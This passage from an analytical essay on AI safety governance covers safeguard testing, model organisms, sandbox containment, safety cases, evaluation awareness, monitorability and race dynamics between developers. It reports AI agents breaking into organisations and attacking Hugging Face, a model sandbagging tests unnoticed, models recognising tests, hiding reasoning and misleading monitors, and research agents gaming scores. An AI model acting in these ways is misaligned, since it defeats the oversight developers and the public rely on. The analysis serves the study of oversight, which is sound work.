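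The administration's own measures do not close this gap. The law firm Arnold & Porter writes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that Trump's September executive order, which renames AI "super intelligence", places no duties on companies. It adds that voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might then hold a careless developer to a higher standard.

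David Sacks, who chairs the President's science and technology council, offers a different reason for not legislating. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop acting as though they needed permission. He is right that each can slow down alone, and both have since done so for short periods. He also said they should stop "pretending" that competition law is an obstacle to slowing down together, which is less convincing now that AI users are suing several developers over an alleged agreement to do so. A voluntary pause by the two leading developers would also reduce the American lead over China, which the administration wants to avoid.

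The comparison between delay and disaster depends heavily on Huang's claim that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. If the risk were zero, any delay to reduce it would be a pure loss. But the claim covers only 2030, and he gives no calculation for it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous", according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. Even a small risk could justify a delay that reduced it enough, but nobody has shown that a delay would, so this part of the objection still stands.

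### Who gains from the warnings

Critics also ask why companies would warn the public about their own products. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Sacks called loss of control a legitimate worry but said Anthropic had hyped it beyond any evidence. The agent incidents have since provided some evidence of loss of control, but none that it would lead to human extinction. By August 2026 Sacks was calling the plan for outside testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

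Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how such a plan could help the leading companies. An audit costs about the same for large and small companies, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. An audit costing $10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 2% at one with $500 million, which is about the level where the exemption in Anthropic's June framework ends.

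Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have a better reason to object. They cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so an agency that can withdraw models might refuse to let them publish. Townhall describes Meta's open models as the main competitors that Anthropic and OpenAI want to hold back.

Townhall also objects that Amodei's September essay never mentions product liability. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) quotes Huang, who similarly suspects that the companies want relief from laws that already apply to them. Amodei's November outline keeps developers' existing liability, which addresses both concerns, at least on paper.

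LeCun sees the warnings as terrible marketing that frightens the public and damages the industry, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies issue them for profit. Some of the people giving warnings have also left the companies, including Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, who both resigned from Anthropic before criticising the pace of development. Their resignations are hard to explain as part of a plan to protect Anthropic's market share, though they don't show that the two are right.

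The critics have interests of their own. Nvidia was worth $5.3 trillion in September, and a slowdown could reduce demand for its chips. It has also invested billions in AI start-ups that buy those chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). Huang replies that Nvidia's success depends on customers using AI safely. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to the language models he criticises.

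Another complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already does. In 2023, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and three co-authors made this argument against the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They wanted regulators to focus on exploited workers, data taken without consent, synthetic media and the concentration of power. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly objects that calling software "rogue" treats it as a person and hides other important issues. Blaming a rogue agent can make it easier to forget the staff who left a test running after an alert.

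Attention to one kind of harm does not always reduce attention to the other, though. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October address both in the same suits.

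## Whether safeguards can be tested before the capability exists

LeCun's comparison with the turbojet points to a difficulty that his opponents share. Anyone who wants safeguards ready in time has to explain how people could know that they work. The difficulty fits into a short argument:

1. A safeguard has to work before a model with the dangerous capability gets a chance to use it.
2. A full test of the safeguard needs a model with that capability.
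3. So nobody can fully test the safeguard in time.

Some safeguards can be partly tested before the capability exists. A company can hire hackers to attack the servers that hold its model weights, and so learn something about its defences against any attacker. Human testers are less useful for checking whether the company could detect a model's hidden intentions, because a future model might hide them better than any person could. Partial tests may be enough if early failures are small, but not if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could correct the first serious failure.

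David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city that has spent decades building for cars, for example, cannot easily rebuild for anything else. Collingridge advised people to keep control by preferring decisions they could later reverse and by limiting the damage from mistakes.

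The *International AI Safety Report* calls a similar problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave the public unprotected. Karnofsky's case for starting with imperfect rules is one response. Developers and researchers have also proposed several ways to get better evidence sooner.

### Thresholds set below the danger

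If capability grows in small steps, a developer can test its safeguards on a model that is almost dangerous. The gap between the threshold that triggers the tests and the level at which harm becomes possible must be larger than the biggest gain between one test and the next. Suppose harm becomes possible at a score of 100 on some capability scale, and the threshold is 80. If each model gains at most 15 points over the last, a model that scores 79 can be followed by one that scores 94, which is above the threshold but below the dangerous level. If gains can reach 25 points, the next model may score 104, passing both levels in one step.

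A developer can make the steps smaller by testing more often. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies typically plan tests during training, before release and after release. OpenAI also used smaller steps in August 2026. While its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, it trained and tested at a smaller scale to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

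The evidence suggests that the steps in capability between models can be large. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against AISI's simulated company, and a developer that had seen only that result would not have expected GPT-6 Astra to succeed so consistently. The steps may also be coming faster. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. At that pace, a two-month safety check has to allow for about twice as much progress as it would have in 2025.

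Thresholds also depend on tests showing what a model can really do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. Researchers had pushed it to do so, and there is no evidence that it does this unprompted. But a developer that relies on a low score has to rule out deliberate underperformance as the cause.

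### Models trained to misbehave

Developers can also create a system with the bad behaviour they are worried about and see whether their safeguards catch it. Researchers call these systems model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists study. One example is the model that Anthropic trained on 80 faulty environments.

In an earlier example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, but the behaviour persisted, particularly in the largest models. So they did not have to wait for a model that had learned to deceive people by itself to find out that this safeguard could fail.

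Researchers can also use model organisms to test the people who check models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed; it could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data.

Such experiments use models that have been given a bad motive but have only present-day abilities. A monitor that catches these model organisms may still miss a more capable system with the same motive. Deliberate training may also produce cruder misbehaviour than a model would develop by accident. A safeguard that fails against a model organism is probably inadequate, but one that succeeds has not been shown to work against more capable models or subtler misbehaviour.

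### Keeping a new model out of use until someone has checked it

A developer can train a model and examine it before using it for other work, instead of predicting how a future model will behave. The model being tested then has the capability in question. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment check that a model must pass before employees can use it. It has since also required a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to customers.

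In September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in telling users what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could see this decline because it tested for both problems, and it might have missed a decline in something it did not measure.

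The drawback of this approach is that the dangerous model already exists, and the developer has to run it to check it. The July agents attacked Hugging Face at this stage. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The original argument then applies to the sandbox, which has to contain a model more capable than any people have tested it on.

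OpenAI responds by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. It also recommends running such tests with checkpoints from the training run, after a safety analysis. The attacking model is then only slightly weaker than the one the sandbox must contain next. OpenAI now also trains its frontier models without live internet access, so a model trying to escape would have more barriers to get past.

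### Using AI to do the safety research

AI might also help researchers develop safeguards faster. The most detailed evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026. In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, reward hacking, seeking power, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong.

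For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a shared survey of earlier research. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to a monitor. The monitor rejected any method that copied a stronger model or used the test questions. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small open model. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see it before they tried again.

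The score measured how much of the remaining problem a method had removed. On each benchmark, or standard test, the researchers calculated:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which favours methods that help on all of them. Fractions of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0.2. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

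The agents improved all ten behaviours, and the best-scoring method for each also helped on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains remained when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for improving seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip, while the people earned $150.

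Chen and colleagues caution against treating this comparison as a contest. The people could not see their results and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to do well by luck. The result is better evidence that agents can cheaply search through many plausible methods than that they have better ideas than people.

Developers would need a model to help align one more capable than itself, and a smaller experiment comes closer to this. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive, though the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 could use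 the same kind of audit to guide its work.

A monitor and a further review found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its group, and none became a method that the researchers reported. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a system more intent on high scores could tamper with the scoring itself.

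The main limit is that the agents could only work on failures that someone had already learned to measure. A new kind of failure has no benchmark. Some failures may show up only when an agent works for days, so each experiment on them would take days instead of half an hour. Safety research could fall behind even with AI's help, because researchers can usually measure capability gains more quickly.

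*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that a developer who uses AI to do alignment research could build its next model in the false belief that it is safe. Much alignment research consists of judgements that are hard to check, and the AI could make systematic errors in them that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if it was trying to help. This would be worse than the AI failing to find a solution, because the developer would know about that failure and could stop. Anthropic's study avoided the problem by using tasks with clear scores, so its success is weak evidence about research without them.

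### What a safety case contains

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from all these methods is sufficient. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that the argument must be defensible and specific to a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe in a sealed sandbox may not be safe with access to a company's email.

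In November, OpenAI asked Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI models, to assess four claims, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims can support a safety case that a model will not secretly work against its developer during internal use.

| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and records of how staff intervened in training | Environments in which cheating earned high grades |
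| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | Results of tests and of deliberate attempts to provoke it | Signs that the model recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Records of what the monitors flagged | Work that nobody monitored |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Trials in which researchers tell a model to misbehave and count how often monitors notice | Misses in those trials |

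The argument is that if training gave the model no reason to work against its developer, and neither tests nor months of internal use have shown it doing so, it probably will not start next week on similar work. The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection, because a record with no incidents is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. Setting out the argument in steps lets a critic dispute one without disputing the rest.

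On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

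The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI would review it. Someone who did not write the case would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws and estimates the risk separately, and the training team would have to answer it. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run. If staff did not acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. Discovering a flaw that might invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, would also trigger plans to pause every affected run.

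Rules like these could have helped in July, since staff would have had to respond to alerts and defend their assumptions about the sandbox. But only senior OpenAI employees have vetoes. thezvi would also give them to the board and technical staff, and wants any attempt at misaligned behaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He considers the proposal far better than current practice but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries about its reliance on listing risks one by one, which can miss the most important risk. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once people use the model. OpenAI extended the idea in November, when it said its new processes included safety cases.

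### How many clean trials are enough

Part of the evidence in a safety case will be tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that a model does something catastrophic with probability p each time it runs. The chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95% upper bound on p at the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np is about 3, and the bound is:

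p ≈ 3/n

After 300 test runs without a failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Claiming with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Even that is weak assurance if the model does a million tasks a day, because a rate of one in a million would mean one failure a day on average.

Three million runs are affordable for short tasks, but not for the long tasks on which dangerous behaviour may appear. The median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's simulated company was $168. At that price, three million runs would cost about $504 million, excluding the cost of reviewing the results.

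In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU. If each break-in counts as one failure, the best estimate is about 2.1 failures per 100,000 runs, with a 95% upper bound of about 5.5. At the estimated rate, a million similar runs would produce about 21 break-ins. If the review had found no break-ins, the upper bound would have been 3 ÷ 141,000, or about 2.1 per 100,000, so even this many runs could not have ruled out failures at lower rates.

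These figures don't apply to ordinary use, because the runs were tests of hacking, they involved several models, and a break-in could happen only where a faulty set-up let the model reach the internet. Failures are also often not independent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after sharing a message board, so their behaviour is closer to one failure than to hundreds. Clean results can share a cause too. A developer could run a million clean trials in one well-sealed environment and learn nothing about the next one, where someone has left a connection open.

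Failures can also go unnoticed, as Anthropic's first break-in did for months, so a record can look clean because nobody has found them yet. Some results took months to reach the public. KTVU reports that Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

### Models that recognise tests

The 3/n rule assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. More laboratory tests would have given the same clean result. A language model could do something similar without being programmed to, since it may detect a test from a contrived scenario or an implausible email address. Researchers call this ability to detect tests evaluation awareness.

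Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 300,000 of three million clean runs are informative, and the bound on its failure rate in real use is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises every test, the runs give no bound at all. A developer that does not know what share of tests the model recognises cannot tell which case applies.

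In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to consider a written rule against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they did not. So at least part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

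Newer models have also shown awareness of being tested. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo had seen so much of this awareness in early tests that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. These findings cover only what models wrote down, so they would miss cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

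Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers would track this awareness and block training if it reached levels they had set, according to The Indian Express. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues similarly made their agents discard any method that increased awareness. Both precautions depend on measuring awareness reliably, which becomes harder as models' reasoning becomes less informative.

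More realistic tests also help. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Similarly, AI developers can test a model on real work. OpenAI tested Astra on more than 54,000 tasks taken from its employees' use of Codex, its programming agent. Because these tasks come from real use, they are harder for a model to recognize as tests. However, they are mostly routine and seldom offer the opportunities that would make a loss of control possible. Simulating those opportunities convincingly is also risky, because a model that cannot tell a test from reality may mistake real situations for tests, as Mythos 5 did.

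### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

A developer can read a model's chain of thought to check whether it recognised a test or meant to deceive someone. This is less reliable with OpenAI's Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

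OpenAI gives reasons not to overstate this. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers instructed the model to avoid detection, and the company thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In the test on Codex tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, which fits the company's view that Astra is better aligned.

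But the two findings are hard to separate. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor flags 80% of the cases. Forty flags for Astra would mean it misbehaved 50 times if the monitor still catches 80% of cases, but 100 times, the same as Sol, if the monitor now catches only 40%. These detection rates are invented, and OpenAI's monitors also examine actions, which are harder to disguise than reasoning. Still, a fall in flags is good evidence of better alignment only if the developer knows that detection has not worsened.

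Poorer detection also weakens the statistical bound on the failure rate. If a monitor catches a share d of failures, n runs without a flag give a bound of about 3/(d × n). With 300,000 such runs, the bound is one in 90,000 if the monitor catches 90% of failures and one in 30,000 if it catches 30%.

Some of the decline may come from how developers design their models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so do more of their work before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

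OpenAI is also developing checks that do not rely on written reasoning. Help Net Security describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these classifiers work, they could replace some of the oversight developers are losing. But developers have to test them too, and again they can only use today's misbehaving models to do so.

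People inside the companies have given similar warnings. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. He believes this is why he was dismissed. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company denies this and cites a "significant breach of trust". Whatever the reason, OpenAI's own results for Astra support his warning about monitoring.

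The broadest account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), appeared on 24 November. It drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to IBTimes UK, they described internal models that had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources also said that the systems had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. Business Standard adds that some researchers want companies to restrict access to their most capable systems, and that others question whether to train stronger ones before safety methods improve. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

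These claims fit what OpenAI has published about Astra, and it is unlikely that so many sources are all mistaken. But the sources are anonymous, and the accounts leave out the models' names and how often the models misled anyone. "Impossible" to control could mean that a model kept ignoring its instructions, or that staff could not shut it down, which would be far more serious. Anthropic and OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing, for each internal model, how often their monitors catch misbehaviour that researchers have planted.

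## Whether developers keep safety commitments when rivals press on

Anthropic says it might hold a model back even if doing so hurts the company. Such a promise matters most when keeping it would let a rival overtake the company. A simple mathematical model shows why even a developer that fears a disaster might then break its promise.

### A race between two developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

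score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose developer A has a capability of 0.8, B has 0.6, and both know this. If both take every precaution, they score −0.2 and −0.4, so A wins and nothing goes wrong. But B can win by cutting its safety to 0.7, which raises its score to −0.1 and creates a 30% risk of disaster. A can retake the lead by cutting its own safety to 0.85, and B can then cut again, and so on.

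A and B stop cutting safety when B would do no better by winning than by letting A win. Suppose e is 0.5 and A has cut its safety level to 0.4. B would have to go below 0.2 to win, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. B therefore gives up, and A wins with a 60% chance of disaster. If both had taken every precaution, A would still have won, but the outcome would have been worth 1 to A instead of 0.4, and 0.5 to B instead of 0.2. But if A took every precaution, B could win by taking fewer, so A would need to trust B not to do that.

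In general, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If A's lead doubled to 0.4, its safety would rise to 0.8. If e fell to 0.2, A would take every precaution even with its original lead.

Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, and e is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams each choose 0.2. Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

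### How well the model fits the industry

The leading developers are close together, as in the dangerous version of the race. WPXI reports Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Precautions also use some of their resources, such as the extra computing power needed for OpenAI's monitoring.

The assumption of a single winner fits the industry less well, because companies release one model after another, several sell similar products at once, and a company that falls behind can recover. Companies can also see some of what their rivals do and respond to it, which makes cooperation easier than in a race that happens only once. But if one model could soon build much better successors by itself, a small lead might become permanent, and the industry would look more like a single race with one winner.

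Armstrong and his co-authors also leave out customers, employees and courts, who can penalize carelessness. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on such pressures. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this a few times. He also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi thinks this trade is not worth making, because rivals copy Anthropic's pace as well as its precautions.

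The model's result about knowledge matters for proposals to publish capability scores, since a company that learned how close its rivals were might take more risks. But developers also need to know something about one another to agree on a limit and check that others respect it, so the model supports agreements more than secrecy. The model also assumes that everyone knows how dangerous it would be to skip each precaution. But a developer that thinks a disaster is almost impossible would skip precautions even without a rival.

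### Delays and what they cost

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 and its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra are harder to dismiss than a statement of principle. Altman and Brockman complained of a competitive disadvantage, but by late November OpenAI had already released newer versions of both Astra and Sol, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also begun requiring its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Small-scale research continues. Amodei says the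 delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could lose it almost half that lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because research went on and the company kept selling new products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. But the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October,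 where a false statement could have had legal consequences. Anthropic still decides when its safeguards are good enough to end the delay.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers may use the model during the wait, once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe for internal use. The wait is shorter than the 60 days that Amodei proposes as a legal minimum. He says Anthropic may lengthen it, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic has not said that anyone will check whether staff observe the wait, and that Anthropic itself decides whether research counts as safety or capabilities work. Research on making models follow instructions reliably, for example,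 could count as either.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced these measures. This is some evidence that investors did not expect a six-week delay to do the company serious harm, but it does not show that they reward caution. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The October prospectus had already told investors about a delay, though not its exact terms. Amodei's essay also said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude had helped it to build faster, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Anthropic's share price had been volatile since the listing and had dropped below the initial $83 the week before. Nobody can tell from one day's trading how investors would react to a delay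 of a year, or to one that let OpenAI take Anthropic's customers.

### Promises that companies changed or missed

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years. Because the promise didn't cover later additions, that amount would be only 2% of the total if the company's computing power grew tenfold. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the alignment team, that the team never received the promised share. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reports that Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing its work across the company. The reported break-up of its Preparedness team in the summer of 2026 would fit the same pattern,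 but OpenAI denies it.

Anthropic has changed its promises more openly. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having done all it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But that policy did not include the detailed tests for warning signs that the company had also promised in 2023.

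A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the race model, Anthropic dropped the promise for close races and kept it only for when its lead is large and caution has little downside.

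Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after writing his 2024 article, expects companies to publish early commitments and improve them, so he would not count every revision as a failure. A company might learn that a test measures the wrong thing or that a safeguard does not work. But competition was already a known problem in 2023, and a company that drops a promise because its rivals are close has not learned anything new about what makes a model safe.

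Google, Meta and xAI have disclosed less about decisions that delayed their work or lost them sales. Alberto reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's call in September to slow down, but doing so did not require them to give anything up. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a commitment made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, while Google said it was keeping its commitments. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published one in August.

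Independent ratings give a rough comparison of developers, but these two predate the events of 2026. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, scored Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The two disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind does better, so the ranking depends partly on the criteria. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against superintelligence, which may affect what it counts as adequate. Neither rating measures whether a company would keep its promises under pressure. Anthropic came top in both, and it dropped its pledge to pause two months after the December index.

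### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework includes a clause that covers less careful rivals. When OpenAI announced the clause, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements". Besides the conditions described earlier, it promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar clause, with a promise to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some measures for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

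Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect because it defined danger by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same outcome, Meta's model might no longer count as dangerous.

The best argument for these clauses is that refusing to help someone build a weapon prevents little harm if a rival already offers a model that will help anyone do it. A determined attacker will use the rival's model, and the company that refuses may lose customers and influence to that rival. An honest conditional promise may also be more useful than an unconditional one that the company would abandon under pressure.

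This argument does not carry over to loss of control. Suppose two companies each run a 1% risk of losing control of a system in a given year, and one of them drops its safeguards, raising its own risk to 5%. If the other stays careful, the chance of at least one loss of control is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 6%

If the other company also drops its safeguards, the chance is:

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

OpenAI's condition for an adjustment is that it must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If OpenAI applied this condition strictly, it usually could not weaken its safeguards against misalignment, because a second system that nobody can control adds to the danger from the first.

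OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival also addresses part of the problem in the race model, where the danger grows because each team undercuts the other on safety. A company that keeps this promise can lower its safeguards toward a careless rival's level, but not below it. If every company kept such a promise, none could undercut the others. However, a company has to judge its rivals' safeguards with limited information, and it gains commercially if it judges them to be poor.

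### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

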